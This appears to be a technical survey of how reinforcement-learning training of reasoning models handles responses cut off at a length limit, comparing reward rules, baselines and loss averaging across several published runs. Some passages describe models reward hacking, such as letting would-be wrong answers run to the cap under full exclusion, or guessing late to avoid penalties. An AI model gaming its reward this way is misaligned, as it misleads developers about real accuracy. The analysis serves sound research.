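Under zero reward and under a flat penalty, a right answer earns the same after 500 tokens as just before the cap, so any pressure towards brevity comes from the risk of hitting the limit. Discounting multiplies the reward by a factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1 for every token used, so a shorter right answer earns more. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) defines accuracy as being right within the token limit. It proves that when $\gamma$ is close enough to 1, the best available policy has the highest accuracy and, among equally accurate policies, the shortest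 successful responses on average.

How close $\gamma$ must be to 1 for the more accurate policy to score higher depends on the problem and the model. Suppose one policy is right 90% of the time after 6,000 tokens and another is right 60% of the time after 1,000. With $\gamma=0.99999$, their discounted scores are about 0.85 and 0.59. With $\gamma=0.9999$, they are about 0.49 and 0.54, so the shorter, less accurate policy scores higher.

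### Exclusion and the baseline

Under exclusion only finished responses enter the update, and the baseline no longer drops out. For a baseline $b$, the average contribution of the finished responses is

$$\sum_{\text{finished }y}(R(y)-b)\,\nabla\pi(y)=\nabla(qa)-b\,\nabla q=q\,\nabla a+(a-b)\,\nabla q.$$

The first step holds because the probabilities of the finished responses sum to $q$, which can change, while those of all responses always sum to 1. The baseline therefore affects how strongly training favours finishing.

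**Full exclusion** also computes the baseline from finished responses alone, so $b=a$ and the last term is zero. This leaves $q\,\nabla a$, the finishing rate times the gradient of accuracy among finished responses. *EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) derives the same gradient without the factor $q$ for PPO with a critic trained only on finished responses, because it averages over finished responses rather than all responses.

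This objective does not reward finishing itself. A model that finished one response in a hundred, and was always right when it did, would get the top score. Accuracy among finished responses can also rise when a response that would have ended with a wrong answer runs on to the cap instead. The cut-off rate rose under full exclusion in experiments by He and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues. He and colleagues called this a form of reward hacking.

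If the trainer averages over all responses, the factor $q$ weights each prompt by the fraction of its responses that finish. A prompt on which 90% of responses finish gets nine times the weight of one on which 10% do. Problems that need long answers then have little influence on training.

**Update-only exclusion** keeps the cut-off responses in the baseline with a reward of zero, so $b=qa$. The update becomes

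$$q\,\nabla a+a(1-q)\,\nabla q.$$

Update-only exclusion restores the pull towards finishing, but at only $(1-q)$ times its strength under zero reward. When 40% of responses are cut off, the pull is 40% as strong, and it weakens as the model learns to finish. We can also write the update as $qa\,\nabla[\log(qa)-q]$, so for a single prompt, update-only exclusion maximises the logarithm of the chance of succeeding within the cap, minus the chance of finishing.

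The table gives the weight that each rule puts on the two directions, with numbers for $q=0.6$ and $a=0.75$.

| Rule | Weight on accuracy ($\nabla a$) | Weight on finishing ($\nabla q$) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero reward | $q$ = 0.60 | $a$ = 0.75 |
| Penalty of 1 | $q$ = 0.60 | $a+1$ = 1.75 |
| Update-only exclusion | $q$ = 0.60 | $a(1-q)$ = 0.30 |
| Full exclusion | $q$ = 0.60 | 0 |

Leaving cut-off responses out of the update is harmless if the baseline is zero, because the update is then $\nabla(qa)$, the same as when those responses get zero reward. Davis and Recht analyse a method of this kind, in which the trainer fine-tunes the model on its own right answers and discards everything else. This method approximately maximises the logarithm of the probability of a right answer, which under a cap is the probability of a right answer within the cap.

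Zhou and colleagues add that the extra term favours finishing only if finished responses have a higher average reward than cut-off ones. This is always true when wrong and cut-off responses both score 0 and some answers are right. But scoring right answers 1, wrong answers −1 and cut-off responses 0 would discourage finishing on any prompt where the model's finished answers are right less than half the time.

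#### Group averages and critics

Under GRPO, the group mean estimates $a$ with full exclusion and $qa$ with update-only exclusion, which matches the derivation above. He et al. tested full exclusion as "Adv-Mask-Before" and update-only exclusion as "Adv-Mask-After".

The match is less exact for PPO, where the critic predicts the reward at every token. Training the critic only on finished responses changes its target at each token from the average reward of all continuations to the average reward of those that finish. Suppose only 1% of the continuations from some piece of text finish, and all of those are right. A critic trained on every response learns to predict 0.01 there, while one trained only on finished responses learns to predict 1. The derivation above requires a single baseline for the whole response. PPO's baseline changes from token to token, so the terms need not add up to $\nabla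 a$, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge.

#### How large the bias can be

Zhou and colleagues also give a bound on the bias from exclusion. Write $g$ for the contribution of one response, $(R-b)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)$, and suppose its size never exceeds $\Gamma$. The full gradient is a mixture of finished and cut-off responses, so

$$E[g\mid\text{finished}]-E[g]=(1-q)\bigl(E[g\mid\text{finished}]-E[g\mid\text{cut off}]\bigr).$$

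Each of the two averages on the right has size at most $\Gamma$, which gives

$$\bigl\|E[g\mid\text{finished}]-E[g]\bigr\|\le 2\Gamma(1-q).$$

*EasyPPO* prints the inequality with only $E[g\mid\text{finished}]$ on the left. This would mean that the whole update shrinks to zero as cut-off responses disappear, when it actually approaches the ordinary gradient. The surrounding text discusses a discrepancy, so Zhou and colleagues clearly meant the difference between this update and the ordinary gradient.

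The bias is at most $0.02\,\Gamma$ when 1% of responses are cut off, but this bound rises to $0.8\,\Gamma$ when 40% are cut off, which rules out very little.

### A group of eight

Suppose GRPO samples eight responses to one prompt, of which three are right, two are wrong and three hit the cap. When $k$ of $G$ responses earn 1 and the rest earn 0, the advantage is $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$ for each response that earns 1 and $-\sqrt{k/(G-k)}$ for each that earns 0. *Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2026) uses the same formula. Under zero reward, all eight responses count, so $k=3$ and $G=8$, and the advantages are +1.29 and −0.775. Under full exclusion, only the five finished responses count, so $k=3$ and $G=5$, and the advantages are +0.816 and −1.225.

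| Rule | Each right | Each wrong | Each cut off | Sum, finished | Sum, cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero reward | +1.29 | −0.775 | −0.775 | +2.32 | −2.32 |
| Cut-off scored −1 | +1.155 | 0 | −1.155 | +3.46 | −3.46 |
| Full exclusion | +0.816 | −1.225 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Update-only exclusion | +1.29 | −0.775 | 0 | +2.32 | 0 |

The two sums measure how strongly each rule favours finishing. Zero reward pushes finished responses up and cut-off ones down by the same total. The penalty does so more strongly, but it doesn't push wrong answers either way, because their score happens to equal the group average. Under full exclusion, the pushes on finished responses cancel out, and training only shifts probability from wrong answers to right ones. Update-only exclusion pushes finished responses up on balance but doesn't directly push cut-off ones down. Cut-off responses lose probability only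 because all the probabilities must sum to 1.

The differences are larger in groups with few finished responses. If one response is right and seven hit the cap, the right one gets an advantage of +2.65 under zero reward and under update-only exclusion. Under full exclusion it is compared only with itself, so its advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. This is a drawback, because a lone success on a hard problem is the kind of response a developer would most like to reinforce.

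If the only finished response is wrong and cut-off responses get zero reward, all eight responses score 0 and training reinforces none of them. If cut-off responses score −1 instead, the wrong answer has an advantage of +2.65, and training reinforces it as strongly as it would a lone right answer.

### Four ways of answering

We can't tell from the direction of a single update where training will end up, so we compare four styles that a model might adopt on a hard problem.

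- In *full reasoning* the model works through the whole problem. It finishes half the time and is then right 90% of the time. We assume that its cut-off responses would have been right just as often.
- *Brief* answers always finish and are right 60% of the time.
- *Rambling* finishes only 20% of the time, on attempts where the answer came easily, and 95% of those answers are right. Without a cap, half of all its responses would come out right.
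- The last style, *reasoning with a late guess*, is full reasoning until just before the cap. If the model is not done by then, it guesses and is right 20% of the time. It always finishes, with an accuracy of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55.

| Style | Finishes | Accuracy if finished | Success within the cap | With a penalty of 1 | Eventual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.45 | −0.05 | **0.90** |
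| Brief | 1.00 | 0.60 | **0.60** | **0.60** | 0.60 |
| Rambling | 0.20 | **0.95** | 0.19 | −0.61 | 0.50 |
| Late guess | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Zero reward makes a model maximise success within the cap, so brief answers score highest. Full exclusion makes it maximise accuracy among finished responses, so rambling scores highest, even though four in five rambling responses never reach an answer. A developer who wants eventual success should prefer full reasoning, but only one of the rules discussed so far scores it highest in this example.

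Under update-only exclusion, the average push on a style is its finishing rate times the gap between its accuracy and the baseline. If the model currently uses full reasoning, the baseline is 0.45, and the pushes are 0.225 for full reasoning, 0.15 for brief answers, and 0.10 for each of the other two styles. Full reasoning gets the largest push, so the model keeps using it.

This depends on the numbers. If full reasoning finished only 30% of the time, the baseline would be 0.27. The push towards full reasoning would be 0.19 and the push towards brief answers 0.33, so training would move the model part of the way towards brevity, even though full reasoning would still have the higher rate of eventual success (0.90 against 0.60).

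To earn a higher average reward than brief answers, full reasoning must finish more than 67% of the time (0.60/0.90) if cut-off responses receive zero reward, and more than 84% of the time (1.60/1.90) if they receive a penalty of 1. It does so under both rules on problems where it nearly always fits under the cap, so the pressure towards brevity falls on the problems that need the most tokens.

The penalty has a larger effect on guessing. If cut-off responses get zero reward, a late guess scores 0.10 more on average than full reasoning, because half of responses would otherwise hit the cap and a guess has a 20% chance of being right. A penalty of 1 raises that advantage to 0.60. The added 0.50 comes from avoiding the penalty, whether or not the guess is right.

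### When a guess pays

Let a right answer score 1, a wrong answer $w$ and a cut-off response $c$. Suppose the model is about to hit the cap and could guess with a chance $g$ of being right. The guess has an expected score of $g+(1-g)w$, and running on scores $c$. Guessing pays when

$$g>\frac{c-w}{1-w}.$$

Exclusion fits the same formula, because a response with an advantage of zero affects the update as if it had scored exactly the baseline. So $c$ equals the baseline, which is $a$ under full exclusion and $qa$ under update-only exclusion.

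| Treatment | Right, wrong, cut off | A guess pays if its chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Zero reward | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Penalty of 1 | 1, 0, −1 | −1 (always pays) |
| Cut-off scored above wrong | 1, −1, 0 | 0.5 |
| Update-only exclusion | 1, 0, baseline | $qa$ |
| Full exclusion | 1, 0, baseline | $a$ |
| Estimated outcome | 1, 0, estimate | the estimated chance of success |

Giving cut-off responses zero reward makes any guess with some chance of success worthwhile, and penalising them makes even a guess that is certain to be wrong worthwhile. For a model that uses full reasoning in the example above, the thresholds are 0.45 under update-only exclusion and 0.90 under full exclusion, so training under either rule would discourage a guess with a 20% chance of success. The rule in the last row has the right threshold for eventual success, provided the estimate is accurate.

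Research on hallucination uses the same calculation to decide when a model should say it doesn't know. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that when right answers score 1 and everything else scores 0, saying "I don't know" is never the best choice. It proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds $t$, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a mistake. Setting $w=-t/(1-t)$ and $c=0$ in the formula gives a threshold of exactly $t$.

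*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) uses such scores directly in training, with a penalty of $\lambda$ for wrong answers and a threshold of $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. If cut-off responses also scored 0 in such a scheme, running out of tokens would score the same as admitting ignorance. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which scores short factual answers in a similar way, avoids this problem by counting cut-off answers as errors. It also cautions that a scoring rule gives the model an incentive but doesn't ensure that the model can accurately estimate its own chance of being right.

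Guessing can raise the expected score well before the response reaches the cap. At any point in a response, $c$ in the formula is the expected score from continuing instead of answering now. Suppose that with 1,000 tokens left, the model has a 30% chance of reaching the right answer before the cap and a 70% chance of reaching it eventually. If cut-off responses get zero reward, the model should stop and give any answer with a better than 30% chance of being right, whereas to maximise eventual success it should guess only if that chance is above 70%. If the model also has a 10% chance of finishing with a wrong answer before the cap, the other 60% of its continuations are cut off. A penalty of 1 for being cut off then lowers the expected score from continuing to 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3. Even a wrong answer scores 0, so the model does better by giving any answer than by continuing.

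If some responses happen to include an early answer, and those responses score better on average, training makes early answers more common. This can happen even if the model does no planning and has no information about where the cap is.

### How the trainer averages the loss

Two developers with the same advantages can still train differently, because they must combine thousands of token-level pushes into one update. With $T_i$ tokens in response $i$ and $N$ tokens in the group of $G$ responses, the two common weights on each token are

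$$\text{per response: }\frac{A_i}{G\,T_i},\qquad\qquad\text{per token: }\frac{A_i}{N}.$$

GRPO originally averaged the loss over the tokens in each response. Liu and colleagues show that this biases training on length, because dividing by the response's length $T_i$ shrinks the update per token for longer responses. Tokens in short correct responses are reinforced more, and tokens in long wrong responses are penalised less. The ordinary policy gradient does not divide by length. A cut-off response has the maximum length, so it gets the smallest penalty per token of any failed response.

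This example uses the earlier group of eight under zero reward. Each right answer has 3,000 tokens, each wrong one has 4,000, and the cap is 8,000. The table gives the push per token as a multiple of the push against a token in a wrong answer.

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Cut-off responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push on each token, averaging per response | +2.2 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Push on each token, averaging per token | +1.7 | −1 | −1 |
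| Share of total weight, averaging per response | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Share of total weight, averaging per token | 32% | 17% | 51% |

Averaging per response discourages each token in a cut-off response half as strongly as averaging per token. With per-token averaging, the three cut-off responses supply just over half of the total weight in the update. A developer who switches between the two changes how strongly training discourages rambling without changing the reward.

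To test the effect on length, Liu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on competition mathematics. Under ordinary GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after the gains in reward had slowed. When they removed the divisions by length and by the standard deviation, responses stopped getting longer, and wrong answers on the test problems were substantially shorter. Because they removed both at once, the comparison doesn't show how much was due to each. They also found the division by length in all five open-source implementations of PPO they examined, though the definition of PPO does not include it.

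Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) dispute part of this explanation in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, arguing that the loss does not simply shrink with length because a longer response adds terms to the sum as well as to the divisor. That is true of the loss for a whole GRPO response, which equals $-A_i$ at the start of each update, whatever the response's length. But the weight on each token's gradient is still proportional to $1/T_i$, and Liu and colleagues' argument is about this per-token weight, so the two claims are compatible.

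Fatemi and colleagues have another explanation for growing length, based on the end token. When a finished response has a negative advantage, the update makes its end token less likely, so the model becomes more likely to keep writing at that point. A cut-off response has no end token, so a negative advantage lowers the probability of continuing at every step and leaves more probability for stopping. Under zero reward, wrong answers therefore make the model less likely to stop where they ended, while cut-off responses make it more likely to stop, and excluding cut-off responses removes this second effect.

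In PPO, the setting $\lambda$ can also distort training by concentrating the effect of a score on the end of the response. Fatemi and colleagues prove that when $\lambda$ is below 1 and the critic's predictions change little from token to token, the average push on a response of $T$ tokens is proportional to $1/\bigl(T(1-\lambda)\bigr)$. With the common value $\lambda=0.95$, the total push on the response is about that of 20 tokens at full strength, and it falls mostly near the end. A token 100 places before the end gets 0.6% of the final token's share. The score of a cut-off response therefore acts mainly on the text just before the cap, unless the critic has learned to predict the cut-off earlier.

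In a small demonstration, a model trained on four olympiad problems never solved any of them, and every response scored −0.5. Its responses grew longer as the loss fell, which the theory predicts. With $\lambda=1$ this dilution disappears, but errors in the critic's predictions then add up over the length of the response.

Per-token averaging has drawn criticism too. Huang and colleagues show that it makes the balance between encouragement and discouragement depend on the lengths of the right and wrong responses. In the group of eight, the five failures average 6,400 tokens and the three right answers 3,000, so discouragement outweighs encouragement by more than two to one. *EviRover* (2026) objects to this dependence on length in training models that use tools, where a few very long attempts can dominate an update.

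Per-response averaging balances the total weight of right and wrong answers, and *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that this balance keeps the length bias small in GRPO. It finds a stronger effect in GSPO, a variant that limits changes per response rather than per token. In GSPO, right answers come to dominate the updates, and responses keep getting shorter.

Huang and colleagues propose a compromise that averages per token within the encouraged responses and within the discouraged ones, then weights the two groups by their number of responses. In the example, cut-off responses would still supply 75% of the discouragement, but they could no longer make the total discouragement outweigh the encouragement. They compared the three methods on two models and two sets of mathematics problems. Per-token averaging had higher peak accuracy than per-response averaging in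 three of the four settings, but lower final accuracy in three. The largest gap between these two methods was 2.7 points. The compromise had the best final accuracy in three settings, though in two of them it led by only about 0.3 points.

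## Reports from training runs that changed the rule

Much of the advice on cut-off responses comes from teams' reports on how they trained their models. A team usually changes the treatment of cut-off responses along with several other settings, then reports a test score. A good score shows that the combination can work, but it is much weaker evidence of what any one change contributed.

### DAPO's exclusion and graded penalty

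Later teams borrowed heavily from *DAPO*, which ByteDance and Tsinghua University published in March 2025. *DAPO* trained Qwen2.5-32B, a general-purpose base model, on 17,000 competition mathematics problems. For the test, the model attempted each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, an American school competition, 32 times.

The *DAPO* team at first gave cut-off responses a penalty, apparently the same −1 that wrong answers received, which is equivalent to zero reward on a different scale. The paper argues that this rule penalizes sound reasoning just for being long, which could give the model a misleading signal about whether the reasoning was valid. When the team excluded cut-off responses from the update, training became more stable and accuracy rose.

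*DAPO* then proposes the graded penalty described earlier. In full, the trainer adds the following to the usual score of 1 or −1 for a response $y$ of $|y|$ tokens:

$$R_{\text{length}}(y)=\begin{cases}0 & |y|\le 16{,}384\\[4pt] \dfrac{16{,}384-|y|}{4{,}096} & 16{,}384<|y|\le 20{,}480\\[4pt] -1 & |y|>20{,}480.\end{cases}$$

A right answer scores two points more than a wrong one, and 1,000 extra tokens on the ramp lower the score by 0.24 points. Another 1,000 tokens of checking therefore raise the expected score only if they increase the chance of being right by more than 12 percentage points.

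The ramp also changes the best point to give up. A wrong answer at 16,384 tokens scores −1, but a wrong answer just before the cap scores about −2, no better than a cut-off response. A model that is making no progress scores best by stopping before the ramp begins, about 4,000 tokens earlier than it would need to under a flat penalty.

This penalty seems inconsistent with the argument for exclusion. If trainers shouldn't mark down sound reasoning for its length, they shouldn't take half a point from a right answer of 18,432 tokens either. *DAPO* presents the deduction as a signal to avoid excessive length. But each response gets a single score, which doesn't distinguish a deduction for length from a deduction for an error.

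### Reading the cumulative table

*DAPO* reports its results as a series of additions to plain GRPO. The table below also includes three later runs listed in verl's *Recipe* (2025), the documentation for the open-source training library the DAPO team used to build its system. Scores are percentages on AIME 2024.

| Technique added | Original runs | Later runs |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain GRPO) | 30 | |
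| Exclusion | 36 | |
| Higher limit on probability increases | 38 | |
| Graded penalty | 41 | 44 |
| Per-token averaging | 42 | 50 |
| Dynamic sampling | 50 | 52 |

The change in the third row raises, from 20% to 28%, the limit on how much one update can increase a token's probability. Dynamic sampling replaces any prompt whose responses are all correct or all wrong, since such prompts provide no training signal for GRPO.

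In the table, the score rose six points when the team added exclusion and three when it added the graded penalty. These gains may depend on the order of the steps, because the team tested each technique only on top of those already added. It added exclusion while the trainer was still averaging the loss per response, which gives cut-off responses less weight than per-token averaging does. Exclusion would have removed more of the update if the team had added it after the switch to per-token averaging.

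The later runs show that these attributions are unstable. Per-token averaging added one point in the original series and six in the later one, while dynamic sampling added eight points in the original series and two in the later one. Some of that difference may come from hardware and software, because the 44% run used different graphics processors from the other two runs and an older software package. *DAPO* warns that small changes in initial conditions can lead to very different results.

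The increase in AIME score from 30 to 36 is the cleanest evidence for exclusion because nothing else changed, but it appears to compare only one training run with one other. Six points is slightly less than two more correct answers, and repeating the test 32 times reduces the noise in the test but not the variation between training runs.

The table also can't be fully cumulative. According to verl, most of the paper's experiments, including the best one, did not use exclusion, because it "somehow" overlapped with the graded penalty. The team must therefore have dropped exclusion at some point. If it did so when it introduced the penalty, the step from 38 to 41 measures the effect of replacing exclusion with the penalty. Either way, the 50% result is not evidence for exclusion, although developers often adopt exclusion as part of DAPO.

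### Exclusion and longer contexts

DeepCoder, a 14-billion-parameter programming model from 2025, is the best-known example of excluding cut-off responses to preserve long reasoning. Luo, Tan and colleagues started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which already reasoned at length, and trained it on 24,000 programming problems with automatic tests. The cap on response length was 16K tokens at first and 32K from step 180. The team excluded cut-off responses to avoid penalising "thoughtful but lengthy outputs that exceed the current context limit", as quoted in VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model*.

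The finished model scored 60.6% on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, when the test allowed 64K tokens. Agentica's *DeepCoder 14B Preview*, the page that accompanies the model, credits exclusion for its ability to use twice the length it had in training. It gives these scores:

| Model | 16K tokens | 32K tokens | 64K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCoder | 45.6% | 57.9% | 60.6% |
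| Starting model | 50.2% | 53.0% | 53.0% |

DeepCoder gains 2.7 points when the response limit rises from 32K to 64K. The starting model gains nothing, probably because few of its longer attempts would have succeeded. A model can gain from a higher limit only if some of its responses need the extra length. DeepCoder writes longer responses than the starting model, and Agentica acknowledges that a 16K limit often cuts them off. DeepCoder does worse than the starting model at that limit.

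Which model is better therefore depends on the developer's goal. DeepCoder has higher eventual success, as far as a 64K limit can measure it, while the starting model has higher success within 16K tokens. DeepCoder's longer responses help it at 64K but hurt it at 16K.

It is unclear whether exclusion caused the gain, because the team also filtered the problems by difficulty, raised the limit on probability increases, removed two common terms from the training objective and raised the length cap partway through. To isolate the effect of exclusion, the team would have needed a second run that gave cut-off responses zero reward and kept everything else the same, tested at all three length limits. He et al. criticize DeepCoder and several similar projects for not systematically separating the effects of their components.

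Nous Research's *NousCoder-14B* describes a follow-up run on the same training problems, starting from a newer model, Qwen3-14B. The run used update-only exclusion and raised the cap from 32K to 40K tokens during training. On a later version of LiveCodeBench, the trained model scored 63.35% with 40K tokens and 67.87% with 80K, while the starting model's listed score was 60.79% at both lengths.

Nous Research also attributes the gain from extra length to excluding cut-off responses, again without a comparison run. But the share of problems the model solved at least once in a group of attempts was no higher with a limit of 80K tokens (78.4%) than with 40K (79.5%). The extra tokens seem mostly to have helped the model succeed more often on problems it could already solve some of the time.

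The responses also quickly grew to fill the available window, and wrong ones grew more than right ones. This would be expected if responses heading for a wrong answer could avoid the penalty by running past the cap. The team instead suspected the way the trainer averaged the loss, and tried three versions of the update, two with per-token weighting. The lengths grew almost identically in all three. That makes averaging a less likely cause, but doesn't establish that excluding cut-off responses was responsible, because GRPO can lengthen responses without that exclusion.

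### Steadier training and falling test scores

Open-R1 was Hugging Face's public attempt to reproduce DeepSeek's reasoning models. A team member, lewtun (2025), logged the experiments in *[Experiment] Training R1-Zero-like models with Open R1*. With default GRPO settings, the responses of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model suddenly became much longer midway through training. The team suspected that cut-off responses were destabilising training.

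Excluding cut-off responses mostly stabilised runs that updated the model four times on each batch of responses. Within days lewtun was calling exclusion "essential to stability". But other changes had also made training more stable, including removing the term that penalises a model for moving too far from a reference copy. Cut-off responses were probably not the only cause of the instability.

Exclusion also did not stop the model from producing endless text. In one example, the model worked through a puzzle about dwarves and teacups, reached its conclusion and then produced an unbroken string of hyphenated nonsense. Under exclusion, the update does not directly make such a response less likely. lewtun thought the main cause might be updating four times per batch.

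Then, in a run with exclusion on about 20,000 problems, the training reward kept rising while scores on AIME 2024 and MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose at first but later fell. The team suspected that the training problems were too easy or too unlike the test problems. Leaving out the easier problems reduced the decline. When the team switched to the DAPO problem set, training reward and test scores improved together.

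The log suggests that exclusion stayed on in those later runs. If so, exclusion alone cannot explain the decline, though it could have worsened the decline on some problem sets. The log includes no comparison of test scores with and without exclusion on the same problems, so its role in the decline remains unknown.

### Different rules at different stages

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes NVIDIA models of 8 and 14 billion parameters trained in stages, each with its own length cap and rule for cut-off responses.

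| Stage | Cap | Treatment of cut-off responses |
|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | 12K | Scored by a reward model, usually low |
| Following instructions, with reasoning | 8K, then 16K | Exclusion |
| Following instructions, without reasoning | 8K | No exclusion |
| Mathematics, first stage | 24K | Exclusion |
| Mathematics, second stage | 32K | Zero reward |
| Programming | 44K–48K | Zero reward |

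The first mathematics stage was meant to shorten overlong reasoning. Between 30% and 50% of responses hit the length cap at the start, and the team judged that giving them zero reward would penalise long reasoning on hard problems too heavily and make training unstable. After about 100 steps of training with cut-off responses excluded, the cut-off rate had fallen to around 15%. The team then raised the cap to 32K, which only 5% to 10% of responses hit at first, and switched to zero reward to limit response length.

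That fall in the cut-off rate is surprising, because full exclusion does not reward finishing. It shows that exclusion does not always lead to rambling. One possible explanation is that the excluded responses still counted in the baseline, which *Nemotron-Cascade* does not specify. Training would then still have favoured finishing, though more weakly. Another possibility is that wrong answers tended to be longer than right ones, so training against them shortened responses in general.

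A third mathematics stage raised the cap to 40K because the models were not using all of their 64K test allowance. Accuracy on the hardest AIME problems rose from 30% to 40% in that stage. Over all three stages, the 8-billion-parameter model that could answer with or without extended reasoning improved from 75.2% to 81.9% on AIME 2025. The caps, the rules and the amount of training all changed between stages, so the results don't show how much each contributed to these gains.

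The stage based on human preferences shows that marking down unfinished reasoning need not do harm. A second model scored the responses. It normally saw only the final answer, but if the reasoning hadn't ended, it received the entire unfinished text and usually gave it a low score. The team chose not to exclude unfinished responses in this stage because it wanted to encourage concise ones. The same 8-billion-parameter model then improved from 59.2% to 70.2% on LiveCodeBench, although the stage contained no programming problems. The team credits a reduction in repetition and verbosity. The scores for finished answers must have mattered as well, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the low scores for unfinished ones.

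Its successor, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), again left exclusion off for the preference stage, this time with a 16K cap. It also left exclusion off for a long-document stage, where the limit for the prompt and response together was 49K tokens.

### The case against exclusion

The practitioner kalomaze (2026) argues in *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs* that developers should stop excluding rollouts altogether. The post's three main objections to exclusion vary in strength.

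One objection is that excluding cut-off responses does nothing to discourage the behaviour in them: "Masking does not induce pressure. It is the absence of pressure." This is right about full exclusion, but update-only exclusion still encourages the model to finish its responses, though less strongly.

A second objection is that users have no filter that removes overlong responses, so excluding those responses trains the model on a more favourable set of outcomes than users will see. Harder problems usually need longer reasoning, so the excluded responses come disproportionately from those problems, and kalomaze expects the model to get worse at them as a result.

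How much this matters depends on the limit that users face. If it equals the training cap, a cut-off response fails the user too, and excluding it keeps a real failure out of training. But DeepCoder was trained with at most 32K tokens, and Agentica recommends allowing at least 64,000 in use. Some responses that hit the training cap would therefore have reached a right answer for users who follow that recommendation, and zero reward would have discouraged such responses. Under either limit, there is still a concern that hard problems lose influence on training.

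The third objection is that DAPO-style exclusion is inconsistent, because the baseline still includes responses that the update leaves out. kalomaze sees this as a second bias with unpredictable effects. But the inconsistency also preserves the incentive to finish responses, so a developer who accepts the first objection should prefer DAPO-style exclusion to full exclusion.

kalomaze also rejects verl's remark that exclusion and the graded penalty overlap. The penalty lowers the scores of long responses, so training favours shorter ones, whereas exclusion has no reliable effect on length. The post does allow for a case in which the two work together. If the penalty shortened responses until none hit the cap, exclusion would have nothing left to exclude. But the penalty may be too weak to achieve that, and many public implementations use exclusion without it.

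The post presents Open-R1 as a warning, but acknowledges too many confounding variables to show that exclusion caused the decline in test scores. Open-R1's team later announced that it had solved the mystery by increasing the number of prompts per batch from 32 to 128. kalomaze interprets the same charts differently, because one run with 128 prompts seemed to be heading for collapse while a run with 64 on the same test had held up. Neither interpretation shows whether exclusion caused the decline.

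This dispute depends on what cut-off responses usually contain. *DAPO* and DeepCoder both argue for exclusion on the assumption that many are sound reasoning that reached the length limit. Yet *DAPO* also reports that excessively long responses often contain gibberish and repeated words, and uses this to argue for per-token averaging, which penalises them more heavily. If most cut-off responses are like this, excluding them leaves unpenalised the text that a developer should want to discourage. The right balance between exclusion and penalty could differ between models, and even between the start and end of one run.

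For developers who want to control length, kalomaze suggests counting cut-off responses as failures, using the graded penalty alone, or first fine-tuning the model on shorter examples of its own reasoning.

### Options in the training libraries

Many developers get their rule from their software. In TRL, Hugging Face's training library, the developer supplies the function that scores each response. One example in the *TRL documentation* looks for an answer in a marked box and returns 0 if it finds none, so most cut-off responses would get zero reward. Developers can instead exclude cut-off responses by turning on `mask_truncated_completions`, a setting the Open-R1 team had proposed in its log. Unsloth's *Advanced RL Documentation* lists this setting as off by default and notes that DAPO recommends it for stability.

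The DAPO recipe in verl does not exclude cut-off responses. It offers the graded penalty as an option, with settings for the ramp's length and the largest deduction. The written explanation could mislead a developer because it describes the penalty as starting when a response exceeds the maximum length, but in the accompanying code the penalty starts 4,096 tokens before the maximum. According to NVIDIA's *An in-depth Walkthrough of DAPO in NeMo RL*, the library's DAPO example uses the same ramp and 20,480-token cap.

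Another library, ms-swift, offers exclusion and the graded penalty as separate options. The settings on its *DAPO* page turn on both, whereas verl's DAPO instructions use the penalty alone. When both are on, the update leaves out the responses with the largest deductions, so the penalty acts directly only on responses that finish on the ramp, between 16,384 and 20,480 tokens.

A separate guide from verl (2025) recommends watching the cut-off rate and advises that a rate above 10% often means the cap is too tight. *Nemotron-Cascade* ran each mathematics stage for 100 to 200 steps, depending on how quickly the cut-off rate fell to 10%.

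## Controlled comparisons of keeping and excluding cut-off responses

The cut-off rate depends on the scoring rule as well as on the cap. Four papers isolate the effect of the rule by training the same model more than once on the same problems and changing only how cut-off responses are treated. Two of them, by He and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues, each compare full exclusion, update-only exclusion and no exclusion. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), which describes a 7-billion-parameter NVIDIA model, compares training with and without exclusion at four caps. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does the same at three caps. In the runs without exclusion, a cut-off response generally scored the same as a wrong answer, so these runs test the effect of giving cut-off responses zero reward.

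| Experiment | Starting model | Training method | Cap (tokens) | Type of exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | GRPO | 8K | Full, update-only |
| Zhou and colleagues, programming | Qwen3.5-9B | PPO | 32K | Full, update-only |
| Zhou and colleagues, mathematics | Qwen3.5-9B-Base | PPO | 8K | Full, update-only |
| *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GRPO | 8K, 16K, 24K, 32K | Not specified |
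| Liu, Liu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B and its base version | PPO update, no critic | 8K, 16K, 20K | Not specified |

Most of the results appear to come from one training run per rule, so small differences between rules mean little.

### More unfinished responses under full exclusion

He and colleagues trained three copies of the same reasoning model under a cap of 8K tokens, with 16 responses to each problem. The three rules had different effects during training:

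| Rule | Cut-off rate | Accuracy among finished responses | Success within the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero reward | Fell | Dropped sharply early on | Rose |
| Update-only exclusion | In between | Dropped sharply early on | Rose |
| Full exclusion | Rose steadily | Rose | Fell |

These are the directions that the objectives derived earlier would predict.

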